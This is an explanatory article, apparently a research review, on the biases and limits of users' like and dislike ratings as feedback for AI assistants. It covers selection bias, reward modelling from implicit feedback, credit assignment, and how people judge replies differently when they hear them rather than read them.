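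Its result was still imprecise, with a 95% interval of 37.6% to 72.0%. The interval contained the true value in all 50 repetitions with different simulated users, but it was typically about 40 points wide. A developer could learn from such an interval not to trust the raw ratings, but could hardly tell whether a new version of an assistant was slightly better than the old one.

The researchers also varied the strength of the bias. When dissatisfied users were up to 30 times as likely to respond, the error was 43.0 points for the plain share of likes and 12.9 for the informed model. When satisfied and dissatisfied users responded equally often, the plain share was 2.5 points off and the informed model was 12.5 points off, because it corrected for a bias that wasn't there.

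The test favoured the method in some respects. The simulated response rates for satisfied users ranged from 2% to 12% and averaged 7%, the same value the model's assumption was centred on. Users in the main test rated 16.7% of replies, far more than real users do, and they never pressed the wrong button.

A developer with a real product would have to find suitable assumptions. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest using the ratio of dislikes to likes as a rough estimate of how much more likely dissatisfied users are to respond than satisfied ones. This estimate is right only if about half of the replies are good. For the invented assistant, the ratio is 100 to 90, or about 1.1, but dissatisfied users are really ten times as likely to respond. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that the estimate is safe when between 30% and 70% of replies are good, a range they consider wider than any commercial product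 would need. However, the deployed system they cite had an estimated quality of 83%, which is outside that range.

### Learning from users who do nothing

Selection bias also affects training. Suppose a developer trains a reward model by treating every liked reply as good and every other reply as bad. Since almost no replies get a like, most good replies would count as bad. The model would also learn to favour the subjects that attract likes.

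In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to train on actions that show approval, such as copying, sharing or liking a reply. They point out that people often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy a good reply in casual conversation. A missing action therefore means different things in the two cases.

The method, ImplicitRM, divides users into four groups. Some are satisfied and inclined to act, and only these produce a visible signal. Others are satisfied but passive, dissatisfied but otherwise inclined to act, or dissatisfied and passive. All three look the same in the log. Training then repeats these steps:

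1. One part of the model estimates y, the probability that the reply satisfied the user. Another part estimates t, the probability that this is the kind of reply on which a user would act.
2. If the user acted, the model counts the reply as good.
3. If not, the model uses y and t to work out how likely the user is to belong to each of the other three groups.
4. It counts the reply as partly good and partly bad in those proportions, then updates both estimates.

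For a user who did nothing, the probability of having been satisfied is essentially

y × (1 − t) / (1 − y × t)

Suppose the model assigns a reply a 90% chance of having satisfied the user. If users act on only 10% of satisfying replies of this kind, doing nothing is weak evidence of dissatisfaction and lowers the probability only to 89%. If they act on 90% of them, doing nothing lowers it to 47%.

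Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three sets of rated written replies, hiding most of the ratings and simulating user actions. They measured how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model explained, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Treating every reply without an action as bad gave 0.12, 0.15 and 0.55 on the three sets, while ImplicitRM gave 0.31, 0.52 and 0.79. The best competing method on each set came fairly close, with 0.28, 0.48 and 0.75. Standard inverse propensity weighting gave 0.06 on the first set, worse than no correction, probably because it still treated missing approval as disapproval.

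Both parts of the method contributed. On the third set, the score dropped from 0.79 to 0.65 when the model could not learn which replies prompt action, and to 0.68 when it could not treat any unmarked reply as good.

The researchers prove that the training objective is "unbiased", as the paper's title puts it, if the model's estimated group probabilities are correct. That condition is demanding because the visible actions reveal only the product of two rates: the share of users who were satisfied and the share of those users who acted. If users like 9% of a kind of reply, 90% could have been satisfied and a tenth of them acted, or 10% could have been satisfied and nearly all of them acted. The proof does not show that training will find the right split.

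The simulation was also easier than real use. A simulated user's chance of acting on a reply depended on whether the reply was good, not on its subject, so the test did not reproduce the difference between factual questions and casual conversation. The researchers varied the share of good replies that simulated users acted on from 10% to 90%, while users of the text products described earlier rated only about 2% of replies or fewer.

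ImplicitRM receives the request and reply as text, and assumes that for a given pair, a user's inclination to act is unrelated to their satisfaction. This assumption could fail for a spoken assistant. When an assistant talks over someone, the interruption could make that person both less satisfied and less inclined to do anything but hang up, and a transcript might not show it. Giving the model audio and timestamps could reduce the problem.

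### Failures that nobody reports

All of these corrections need at least some users to report each kind of failure. If nobody ever disliked the 8,000 replies with unnoticed errors, the developer would have 90 likes and 80 dislikes, but no ratings from those 8,000 to weight. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes the equivalent problem for recommendations, where a probability of zero makes the inverse weight infinite and the method does not apply.

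No formula based only on likes and dislikes can correct for unreported failures, because two assistants of different quality can receive the same ratings. For example, one assistant might give 90,000 good replies, 2,000 noticeable failures and 8,000 errors that nobody notices. Another might give 98,000 good replies and 2,000 noticeable failures, but have users who are slightly less likely to press the like button. If both receive 90 likes and 80 dislikes, the formula will give them the same score, which must be wrong for at least one of them.

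Users who miss an error may also like the reply. If they did so as often as users who received good replies, the first assistant would gain eight more likes, for a total of 98. Weighting these by the correct propensities would give an estimate of 98,000 good replies. The developer would have accurately estimated how many users were pleased, but would have counted 8,000 false answers as good replies.

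The original example is less extreme, since users dislike 0.25% of the unnoticed errors. But to calculate that percentage, a developer would have to divide the 20 dislikes by the total number of such errors, which is unknown. The 20 reported errors may also differ from the rest. A user who hears the wrong time for a train will probably find out at the station, but one who hears the wrong date for a battle may never find out. Giving each report a weight of 400 could therefore produce the right total number of errors but make nearly all of them appear to be about trains.

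The 2022 paper offers a partial remedy for recommender systems. If the probability of observing something is zero at one time but not at another, the paper's method uses data from the other time, assuming that the relevant behaviour stays the same. An assistant's developer could do something similar by asking users about an answer the next day, when some would have discovered a mistake in it. This would still miss errors that nobody discovers.

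To count the errors that users don't notice, someone has to check the facts in replies chosen regardless of whether users rated them. If a developer had checkers review 1,000 randomly chosen replies from the hypothetical assistant, they would find about 80 unnoticed errors, give or take nine. The checkers could not replace users' own ratings, however. When Hong and colleagues asked three customer-service professionals to judge whether replies had pleased or displeased users, the professionals' judgments matched the users' feedback in only 66% to 74% of cases.

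## What a dislike leaves unexplained

A dislike doesn't show what went wrong. The user may have objected to the reply's words, speed or sound, or to something that happened several turns earlier. Different parts of the system cause these faults, so a developer who guesses the cause may repair the wrong part.

### One dislike, many causes

In *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023) collected 199 failures from 107 regular users of assistants such as Alexa and Siri and sorted them into 12 categories by source. One user asked for the temperature in Murrieta, California, and was given the temperature in Marietta, Georgia. Another asked for the product of four numbers, but the assistant cut in after the third and correctly multiplied only those three. A third asked how old the fighter Johnny Walker was and was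 told when the whisky company was founded. A fourth drove to a restaurant that had closed an hour and a half earlier than the assistant said.

All four users received a wrong answer, and any of them might have pressed the thumbs-down. But the faults lay in the speech recogniser, end-of-turn detection, the interpretation of the request and the facts. Users can also dislike a reply for its tone or voice, neither of which is among the 12 sources.

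Working out the cause of a failure can be hard even with a full description of it. Some participants submitted failures under the wrong heading, and the researchers had to move them. In the final round of checking, two raters agreed on only 70% of cases, although they could read what the user said, how the assistant reacted and what was happening at the time.

A transcript often hides the cause, but other records could help to separate the possibilities:

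| Cause | What the transcript shows | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Misrecognised words | A reply that fits the request as transcribed | The user's audio and the recogniser's confidence |
| Wrong answer | The false statement, which may look plausible | A check of the facts |
| Unwanted refusal | The refusal, but not whether it was justified | A review of the request, including the user's audio |
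| Delay | Nothing | The times when the user stopped speaking and the reply began |
| Interruption | Perhaps a request that ends abruptly | Start and end times for both speakers |
| Unsuitable tone | Nothing | Audio of both speakers |
| Poor voice | Nothing | Audio of the reply as the user's device played it |

Recogniser confidence is the system's estimate of how likely its transcription is to be right. It would not catch every error, since a recogniser could give high confidence to a wrong transcription such as "Marietta".

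### What a reward model learns from transcripts

Suppose a developer has 100 dislikes of spoken replies. Users gave 40 of them because the assistant misrecognised their speech, 30 because it interrupted them, 20 because the content was wrong and 10 because the tone of voice was unsuitable. The developer trains a reward model on the transcripts, labelling every disliked reply as bad. In the 80 cases where the content wasn't the problem, the wording looks acceptable in the transcript, but the reward model learns to penalise it anyway.

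The harm depends on whether the hidden causes of dislikes are related to the wording. If the assistant interrupts people at random, all kinds of replies will get some undeserved dislikes. With enough ratings, these dislikes will lower the scores of good and bad wording by similar amounts, which makes the data less useful but doesn't teach the model a false preference.

A hidden cause does more damage when it correlates with a particular kind of wording. If the synthesiser sounds insincere whenever it reads out condolences, users will dislike sympathetic replies more often. A reward model that receives only the text may learn to penalise sympathy, and the text model will then stop offering it while the voice stays the same.

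Extra records would help only partly. Suppose the developer sets aside dislikes where the recogniser had low confidence, which removes 30 of the 40 misrecognitions, along with three interruptions, two wrong answers and one case of bad tone. The developer then uses timestamps to set aside 24 of the 27 remaining interruptions, but this also removes two more wrong answers because the speakers happened to overlap.

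That leaves 38 dislikes, 16 of which concern wrong content. The share that the text model should learn from has risen from 20% to 42%, but most of the 38 still penalise acceptable wording. Someone would have to listen to the recordings to separate the two kinds, which takes time and is possible only if the company kept the audio.

### Which turn was at fault

As with the Alexa Prize ratings, a score for a whole conversation doesn't show which turns earned it, which is known as the credit assignment problem. If the conversation has T turns and a total score R, the turn scores only have to satisfy

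r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T = R

If a three-turn conversation has a score of −2, its turns could be worth 0, 0 and −2, or 1, −4 and 1, and there is no way to tell which from the total. The Alexa Prize team gave every turn the conversation's score. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional conversations, points out that a common training method called GRPO does much the same.

In principle, a developer could test whether a turn was at fault by replaying the conversation with a different reply there. But the user would respond differently to each alternative, so each would need its own continuation. *MICA* (2026), which proposes a training method for emotional support dialogues, notes that the number of branches grows exponentially. Four possible replies at each of ten turns would produce over a million conversations. The training method in *EIBench* instead uses a simulated user whose emotional state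 the software updates after every reply, so it can reward each turn separately, but real users don't provide a score that updates this way.

A language model can try to estimate how much each turn contributed to a listener's overall rating. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) describes a test on 1,656 video calls between people, averaging 31 minutes and 159 turns. Afterwards, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt. The researchers gave a language model the transcript and one participant's rating, and told it to divide the rating among the other speaker's turns. In a second version, the model also received written descriptions of the listener's pitch, loudness, gaze and facial expressions.

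The two versions disagreed about how to score one speaker's question about whether the other had finished college. From the transcript alone, the model scored the question as neutral or slightly positive, probably because asking showed interest. With the extra cues, the score was clearly negative, and the researchers suggest that the listener may have looked or sounded uncomfortable. Nobody asked the listener, so it is unclear which version was right.

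The researchers then trained reward models on these turn scores. The new models' scores added up to the original ratings far more accurately than those from earlier methods. Their mean squared error was about 24 with the extra cues and 25 without them, compared with 172 for the best alternative. But a rating can be divided among turns in many ways that give the same total, so this doesn't show that the right turns got the credit. The models also gave turns that drew a positive facial expression nearly the same scores as other turns. The average difference was 0.012 with the extra cues and −0.001 without them.

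### Menus and written reasons

Developers can ask users why they disliked a reply. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of research on text models, analyzed one large dataset and found that simple choices between two replies carried most of the information needed to infer annotators' overall preference. Written comments added little to this, but were more useful for explaining how strongly annotators felt and why they disagreed. Developers may therefore not need reasons if they only want to rank two versions of an assistant, but they probably need them to fix its faults.

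Meta's public chatbot *BlenderBot 3* (2022) asked users who pressed the thumbs-down to choose a reason from a short menu. Users of the larger version disliked 2.87% of its turns. They marked 1.15% of turns as off topic or ignoring them, 1.10% as nonsensical or incorrect and 0.16% as rude or inappropriate, and chose "other" for 0.46%. The developers later released conversations with these ratings for research, as *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes.

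A menu of reasons takes one more tap and makes answers easy to count, but users can only choose from the causes its designers thought of. Users put about one in six dislikes of the larger BlenderBot under "other". The same menu would work badly for a spoken assistant, because users would probably choose "off topic" or "incorrect" when the recogniser had garbled their words. Options such as "misheard me", "cut me off" and "sounded wrong" would be more useful, though users can't always tell a misheard request from a misunderstood one.

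Free text has no such limits, but people often write very little. In Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, the researchers interviewed 16 users of conversational assistants about what happens when a conversation goes wrong. Eleven had experience of using assistants for complex tasks and five had little. From the interviews, the researchers identified four barriers to good feedback:

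- **Common ground:** the assistant loses track of the goal, and the user gives up or starts a new chat instead of correcting it.
- **Verifiability:** the assistant makes claims that are tiring to check, so the user accepts them without checking.
- **Communication:** the assistant doesn't ask what the user means, and the user struggles to put the problem into words.
- **Informativeness:** the assistant provides too much or too little, and the user responds with something as brief as "try again".

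One participant admitted to repeating prompts "out of sheer laziness", while another knew what they wanted but didn't have the right adjectives. Some inexperienced users hadn't known they could give feedback. These interviews concerned assistants in general, but two of the barriers could easily be higher in speech, because spoken claims are harder to check than written ones and many people would find it harder to describe what is wrong with a tone of voice than with a paragraph.

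The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface to lower these barriers. Users could highlight part of a reply and comment on it, undo a change, compare two versions side by side or ask the model to explain how it had used their feedback. They could also open a panel where the model asked questions to help them turn a vague complaint into an instruction. Other tools offered ready-made instructions or suggested improvements to a message before the user sent it.

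Twenty participants each completed one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ChatGPT, spending at least 20 minutes on each. The researchers coded every message that evaluated, corrected or guided the model's work:

| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback that said what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Feedback that was clearly expressed | 78% | 85% |
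| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in clarity. The length figures may overstate how much more people wrote, because FeedbackGPT added the text they highlighted to their messages and the count may include that highlighted text.

Better feedback took more work. Nine of the 20 participants felt the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them, and they rated their productivity and the quality of the result almost the same with both systems. They were volunteers working on a task that required feedback. Someone who has just asked a smart speaker to set a timer has much less reason to make the effort.

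Highlighting would be hard to reproduce in speech, since there may be nothing on the screen to highlight. A product with a transcript and a recording could let users mark the moment that bothered them. A conversation that helps users express a vague complaint seems better suited to speech, but the assistant has to ask questions aloud.

### Asking aloud

Deng and Murari (2021), in *When a Voice Assistant Asks for Feedback*, tested whether spoken follow-up questions like Alexa's annoy people. The two Amazon researchers randomly split 50,000 voice assistant users into a group that heard such questions on fewer than 1% of occasions and a group that never heard them. They found no meaningful difference between the groups over three, six and eight weeks in how much people used the assistant, how often they came back the next day or how often they complained unprompted.

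Rare questions therefore seem to do little harm on average, though some annoyed users replied "shut up" or "go away". In separate usage data, the least active users' response rate rose with the number of questions up to three a week, then stopped rising. For moderately active users, it stopped rising at four. For the most active users, it was still rising at five, the highest number the researchers examined.

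These questions covered only whether the assistant had succeeded. Asking why it had failed would take more of the user's time when they were already unhappy. The answer would also pass through the same speech recogniser, so if an accent or a noisy kitchen had caused the original error, the user might have to repeat the explanation too.

The assistant could make answering easier by suggesting likely causes. *FeedAIde* (2026) describes a text-based system that does this for people reporting problems with an app. A language model uses the context to predict up to three things the user might want to report. It then asks two follow-up questions, each with up to three short answers, though users can also reply in their own words. A spoken assistant that had detected overlapping speech might ask, "Did I cut you off, or was the answer wrong?" But a user in a hurry might accept a plausible suggestion,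 and the developer would then record the model's guess as the user's reason.

A model could also infer a reason for every dislike without asking anyone, but no user would confirm the answers. Inferences can be unstable too. The researchers who divided conversation ratings among turns warn that small changes to the model's instructions can significantly change its scores. A developer could check the inferred reasons against users' own explanations for a sample of dislikes, although those explanations may also be wrong.

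### Recording what the user heard

*Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) presents a website that collects written reasons for users' votes and records how they listened. A visitor describes a piece of music, and two AI systems each generate a track. The visitor must play at least four seconds of each before choosing one, calling a tie or rejecting both. The site logs when the visitor plays and pauses each track. After the vote, it invites comments on each track and on the comparison.

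The published example shows how much a vote leaves out. The visitor asked for a Celtic punk song with lyrics about Music Arena. According to the log, they played about 49 seconds of the first track, which lasted over three minutes, and all 30 seconds of the second. They chose the first and praised its sound quality, but commented that its style wasn't quite what they had asked for. They also said they liked the second track's lyrics.

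A model trained only on the vote would treat everything about the first track as better, including its style and lyrics. Based on the listening record, the visitor had probably heard only about a quarter of the winning track, although the site can't detect whether someone skips to a different part.

The reasons also have weaknesses. The visitor submitted them 52 seconds after voting, which is a long time to spend on feedback that most products make optional. The site reveals which systems made the tracks once someone has voted, so a visitor's opinion of a company could influence the explanation.

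A spoken assistant could keep a similar record. If a user pressed the thumbs-down two seconds into a 20-second reply, they could not be objecting to a false statement at the end. They might be objecting to the delay, the voice or the opening words. A dislike after the full reply would rule out much less.

### Whether stated reasons explain ratings

Asking users for their reasons would explain a dislike if people knew what drove their judgments and reported it accurately. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested part of this assumption with PRISM, a public dataset of written conversations from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first scored the importance of seven qualities, including factuality, safety, creativity and helpfulness. They then held several conversations, each starting with a message that up to four models answered. Participants rated every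 answer from 1 to 100, and the analysis included 29,347 ratings. After each conversation, they also scored how well their top-rated answer had done on each quality and how much that quality had influenced their choice.

Length was the feature most strongly linked to ratings, though it was not mentioned in the initial survey. When the researchers compared answers to the same message and adjusted for which model wrote them, ratings rose by 5.56 points for each standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) in length. Lists and headings were associated with a rise of 1.93 points, and refusals or reminders that the speaker was an AI with a fall of 2.14. Cautious language made almost no difference, even though participants had rated the importance of safety at an average of 80.5 out of 100.

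Chen and colleagues tested whether people who said they valued a quality rewarded it more. Stated priorities had no detectable average effect on ratings when the researchers measured each quality from the text, for instance by counting numbers and names as a sign of factual content. The result changed when they instead used other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the answer. People who valued creativity, for example, tended to give higher ratings to models that others found creative.

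Priorities were therefore somewhat informative, and part of the apparent gap came from crude measurement. Answers full of numbers and names aren't necessarily factual. People in this dataset didn't see them as noticeably more factual either, though they did see longer answers that way.

The reasons people gave for their choices followed the same pattern. Citing a quality as a reason was closely related to how well the participant thought the answer had done on that quality (a standardised association of 0.55, where 0 means none), but hardly at all to the matching feature of the text (0.01). Someone who chose an answer because it was "factual" was probably reporting an honest impression, but that impression may have come partly from the answer's length. A developer who took the reason literally would work on accuracy and might see no change in the ratings.

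Specific requests were more revealing. Participants who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. This held even when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. Their software missed about four in five such requests, so it is unclear how well the finding applies to people who hint at what they want.

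Even specific requests did little to help predict individual choices. A model given no information about the participant ranked 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding the participant's requests from other conversations improved this by 0.13 percentage points, the largest gain from any personal information, whereas using a better general model improved it by 1.11 points. Most participants had only a few conversations, so a longer history might help more.

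PRISM's participants gave reasons only for the answer they liked best, so the study can't show how well people explain a dislike of a spoken reply. Listeners may also give different reasons from readers. Still, the results support asking about specific events. A developer can check a yes to "Did I cut you off?" against the timestamps, but if a user calls a reply "unhelpful", the developer still has to find out whether the cause was the content, the delay or the voice.

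## How judgments of heard replies differ from judgments of read ones

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) reports that developers usually get preference data for speech by running a dataset of written replies through a synthesiser. This saves a lot of work, but it relies on people preferring the same replies whether they read or hear them. Two groups of researchers have tested that assumption by presenting the same words as text and as speech.

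### Replies that are too long to listen to

Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, sampled 80 requests of a kind that people might make aloud, such as how to start running. GPT-4 wrote the replies and one of Amazon's synthesisers read them out. Every annotator did both a reading task and a listening task, scoring replies from 0 to 2 on six qualities:

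| Quality | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Only the last three differences were statistically significant. When annotators marked a reply down for its length or amount of information, they thought it was too long or contained too much information in about nine cases out of ten.

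The first three rows are weak evidence that hearing makes no difference to those qualities, because almost every reply got full marks in both forms. If GPT-4 had made more mistakes, annotators might have spotted them more easily in one form than in the other. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) describes a test in which over 500 people judged whether to trust an assistant's answers, some of which were wrong, with explanations either spoken or on a screen. Explanations in both forms helped people but could also mislead them into accepting wrong answers, and people preferred different types of explanation in each form.

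Cho and colleagues then collected preferences on about 20,000 pairs of replies from annotators who could only listen, and who heard both replies before choosing one. They used these choices to train two small open models, Falcon and OLMo. They also wrote instructions based on advice for radio journalists, such as using simple sentences, and added sample replies for the models to imitate. Listeners preferred models that had both the training and the samples to models that had only the samples, by 19 percentage points for OLMo and 10 for Falcon. Each comparison used only 60 pairs.

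The best models did not always give the shortest replies. OLMo's average reply shrank from 211 words to 96, but Falcon's grew from 45 to 51 while becoming easier to follow. When asked which nation had once colonised Goa, the trained Falcon answered only "Portugal", and listeners preferred a longer answer from GPT-4 that added some background.

These results show that training on listeners' choices can improve a spoken assistant's wording. Readers' choices might have produced the same improvement, but Cho and colleagues did not test this by training a second model on readers' choices between the same pairs.

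### The same replies, read and heard

Broukhim and colleagues compared readers and listeners more closely, using 100 exchanges from PRISM, the dataset of written conversations whose participants rated the answers they received. Each exchange had two replies. To get enough variety in length, they drew a quarter of the exchanges from those where one reply was much longer than the other. The Kokoro speech synthesiser read all 200 replies in the same neutral female voice.

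The researchers recruited 106 people in the United States and excluded 12 who failed an attention check. Of the 94 who remained, 48 read the replies and 46 heard them. Each person judged about 20 exchanges. They first read the conversation up to that point, then received two replies one after the other. They rated each reply on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100, and then chose a favourite or declared a tie. Listeners had to play each reply to the end before replaying it. About nine readers and about nine listeners rated each reply.

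When the researchers averaged these ratings, readers and listeners favoured the same reply in 53 of the 100 exchanges, compared with about 50 if both groups had chosen at random.

Much of the disagreement between readers and listeners had nothing to do with sound, so readers' preferences may tell a developer more about listeners' preferences than that result suggests. For 30 of the exchanges, the researchers repeatedly split the readers into two random halves and compared the halves' favourite replies, and they did the same with the listeners. On average, the two halves agreed only 54% of the time for readers and 56% for listeners. Each half had only four or five people, so two full panels of readers would probably agree more often. Even so, many of these pairs of replies evidently had no clear winner, whether read or heard.

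A statistical model of how far each person favoured one reply over the other provides better evidence that hearing matters. The model fitted the data significantly better when the researchers let the effect of hearing vary from exchange to exchange. Hearing the replies typically shifted the preference by about 13 points, towards the first reply in some exchanges and the second in others. These shifts roughly cancelled out, so hearing had no detectable effect on average. A developer therefore can't convert readers' preferences into listeners' preferences by applying the same correction to all of them.

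Listeners also chose a favourite when their ratings of the two replies were closer together. The ratings differed by an average of 27.9 points when listeners chose a favourite and 41.7 points when readers did. In the 30-exchange tests, this difference between listeners and readers remained after the researchers adjusted for how widely each person spread their scores.

When people declared a preference between two replies, the median gap between their ratings was 34 points for readers and 20 for listeners. This difference matters if a developer turns graded ratings into preference pairs. Ignoring pairs rated less than 25 points apart would keep most of the readers' declared preferences but discard more than half of the listeners'.

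### How well one rating predicts another

A like or dislike is one person's judgment, and its value to a developer depends partly on whether other people would have judged the reply the same way. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures this as a share of the variation in ratings:

ICC = S / (S + N)

S is the variation due to differences between the replies, and N is all other variation, including that from people's tastes and momentary lapses. In the version Broukhim and colleagues used, N also includes differences in how generously people score, so two people who rank replies identically still count as disagreeing if one always gives higher scores. In *Intraclass correlation*, Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019) distinguish this measure of absolute agreement from a measure of consistency, and treat a consistency score higher than the agreement score as a sign of such systematic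 differences.

The intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.31 among listeners and 0.24 among readers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Differences between the replies therefore accounted for less than a third of the variation in listeners' ratings.

Averaging helps because people's individual quirks partly cancel out. The average of k people's ratings has the same S but only 1/k as much N. Substituting N/k into the formula above and writing r for the ICC of one person gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

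ICC of an average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Each reply had 9.2 listeners on average. With r = 0.312, this gives 2.87 / 3.56, or 0.81, which matches the researchers' own figure. The same calculation shows what other panel sizes would achieve:

| People per reply | Listeners | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

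*Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* sets out a common guideline for interpreting the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), in which reliability is poor below 0.5, moderate from 0.5 to 0.75 and good from 0.75 to 0.9. By that standard, ratings from one listener have poor reliability and ratings from nine have good reliability. The first few extra listeners help most. Going from one listener to four raises the ICC by 0.33, while going from nine to 20 raises it by only 0.10.

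*Hear Me Out* (2023) reports a similar gain on a task with right answers, judging how relevant a passage was to a question. Individuals were right 68% of the time when reading and 66% when listening. A majority vote of about eight people was right 79% of the time when they read and 76% when they listened.

The ICC could reach 0.81 even though panels could barely agree with themselves on a favourite, because it covers differences among all 200 replies, including the difference between a good answer to one question and a poor answer to another. Choosing between two replies to the same request is harder because they are often about equally good. A single listener's ratings picked the same favourite as the whole panel only 60% of the time, and even this figure is slightly inflated because the listener was a member of the panel. Agreement rose to 76% in the fifth of exchanges where an automatic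 judge's ratings of the two replies were furthest apart.

### What this means for a click

A like or dislike is as unreliable as any one person's rating and less precise than a score out of 100. Developers can't easily average several people's ratings of the same reply, because usually only one person hears it. They can average over many similar replies, for instance to learn whether users like assistants to ask a follow-up question. With enough clicks, random disagreement matters little, but selection bias remains.

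Some listeners rate more generously than others, which is a particular problem for likes and dislikes. In one set of 30 exchanges, these differences in generosity accounted for 26% of the variation in listeners' ratings, and differences between replies accounted for 17%. Asking listeners to choose between two replies avoids this problem because the same person judges both.

When the ICC is low, a user who dislikes a reply may still be accurately reporting that it didn't suit them, even if it would have suited most people. A developer could use that information to personalise an assistant, but should give it less weight when training a single model for everyone.

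The participants were also paid to judge other people's conversations and rated every reply they received, whereas people using a product judge answers to their own questions and usually don't rate them.

PRISM allows a partial check on whether this matters, because the original users had rated the same replies on the same kind of slider. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that they gave these ratings during their own conversations, and that after the first turn each user continued with the model they had rated highest and compared two of its replies at each turn.

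Broukhim and colleagues found that outsiders who read the replies gave an average rating within half a point of the original users' average. Outsiders who heard the replies rated them 7.3 points higher than the original users, who had read them. Being an outsider therefore made little difference to the average rating, but hearing the reply raised it. Similar averages don't show that outsiders and users liked the same replies, since an outsider could rate one reply 20 points higher than the user did and another 20 points lower.

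Because listeners give higher scores than readers, comparing products by their likes can be misleading. If the voice version of an assistant gets a larger share of likes than the text version, users may be responding to the voice rather than to better answers.

### Where readers and listeners disagreed most

In 40 of the 100 exchanges, the user's latest message made sense only with the previous turn. Readers and listeners favoured different replies in 68% of these exchanges and in 35% of the other 60. Random disagreement alone should make the favourites differ in at most about half the exchanges. The higher rate of 68% suggests that hearing the replies sometimes reversed a preference, although with only 40 exchanges, part of the excess could be luck.

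This finding matters for spoken assistants because users often follow up on what they have just heard. However, even the listeners had read the earlier turns, so they had to switch from reading to listening partway through. The disagreement might be smaller in a conversation that is spoken from the start.

The researchers analysed 658 optional comments in which participants explained their choices. Listeners used the words "user" and "help" more often, while readers more often wrote "detail" and "response". The researchers suggest that listeners considered whether a reply served the person asking, while readers paid more attention to the depth of its content. Word counts alone can't establish this, but the exchanges with the largest disagreements show more specifically what people noticed.

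One user asked for an interesting fact about fish. The first reply gave three facts and the second gave one. Readers rated the first reply 82 on average and the second 48, and one complained that the second gave only one fact. Listeners preferred the second reply, rating it 91 on average and the first 58. One said that the first reply "went off course" by giving three facts when the user had asked for one.

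In another exchange, a user wanted something lighter to watch. One reply made a reasonable recommendation but then added an invented continuation of the conversation. Readers rated it about the same as the other reply (68 versus 66). Listeners, who couldn't skip the invented part as readers could, rated it far lower (34 versus 75), and one commented that it "just went off the rails".

In the third, more worrying case, a user asked for a six-month professional wrestling storyline, and one of the two replies was livelier but stopped before the end. Readers rated the unfinished reply 45 and the complete one 73, while listeners rated them 90 and 73. The researchers think a story's structure is harder to check in 72 seconds of narration than on a page. If so, a model trained on listeners' likes could learn that leaving an answer unfinished does little harm if it sounds good.

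Of the 100 exchanges, these three had the largest disagreements between readers and listeners, so they show how the two groups can differ but not how much they usually do. Listeners and readers disagreed least about factual questions and requests for explanations, but the type of request did not significantly predict the size of the effect.

### Other voices and spoken conversations

A single neutral voice might have made all the replies sound alike and so reduced the differences between their ratings. To test this, Broukhim and colleagues had new groups hear 30 of the exchanges in three other voices. In a second test with a different set of 30 exchanges, new groups heard the earlier conversation as well as the replies, with either one voice reading both sides or different voices for the user and the assistant.

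| Test | Condition | Average gap behind a declared preference |
|---|---|---|
| Other voices | Replies read as text | 41.4 |
| Other voices | Original voice | 29.3 |
| Other voices | Male voice | 28.1 |
| Other voices | Second female voice | 26.1 |
| Other voices | Most expressive voice | 36.7 |
| Spoken conversation | Everything read as text | 31.9 |
| Spoken conversation | Only the replies heard | 19.0 |
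| Spoken conversation | Everything heard, one voice | 16.5 |
| Spoken conversation | Everything heard, two voices | 29.1 |

The gap between listeners' and readers' judgments was about the same with the male voice and the second female voice, so the original result was not peculiar to one voice. The gap was smaller with the most expressive voice, whose pitch varied almost twice as much as the original's. But that voice also spoke faster, at 200 words per minute instead of 158, and the difference between its results and the original voice's was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

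The two-voice conversation is the most informative condition because it is the most like talking to an assistant. Its average gap was almost as large as the readers' gap, which suggests that the smaller gaps in the main experiment came partly from that experiment's artificial setting. The one-voice version is harder to interpret because ten of its 22 participants gave nearly the same score to everything, which alone would make the gaps small. When the researchers left out the faster half of participants, the average gap was 19.6, close to the result when people heard only the replies.

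A related result shows that a voice could easily affect a like or dislike. Listeners rated the sound of each reply on a separate slider, and when they rated it one standard deviation higher, they also rated the content about eight points higher. The voice may have influenced their opinion of the words, or they may have given high marks to everything in a reply they liked. A user with only a thumbs-up button can't rate the voice and the content separately.

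### Length and order

Longer replies got higher ratings from both readers and listeners. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with ratings 4.9 points higher from readers and 3.5 points higher from listeners. The difference between these effects was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), so the evidence that listeners care less about length is not strong.

Listeners in Broukhim and colleagues' study gave longer replies higher overall ratings, although Cho and colleagues' annotators, when asked specifically about length, complained that replies were too long. These findings are compatible because a listener can find a reply too long and still prefer it to a shorter one that omits something useful.

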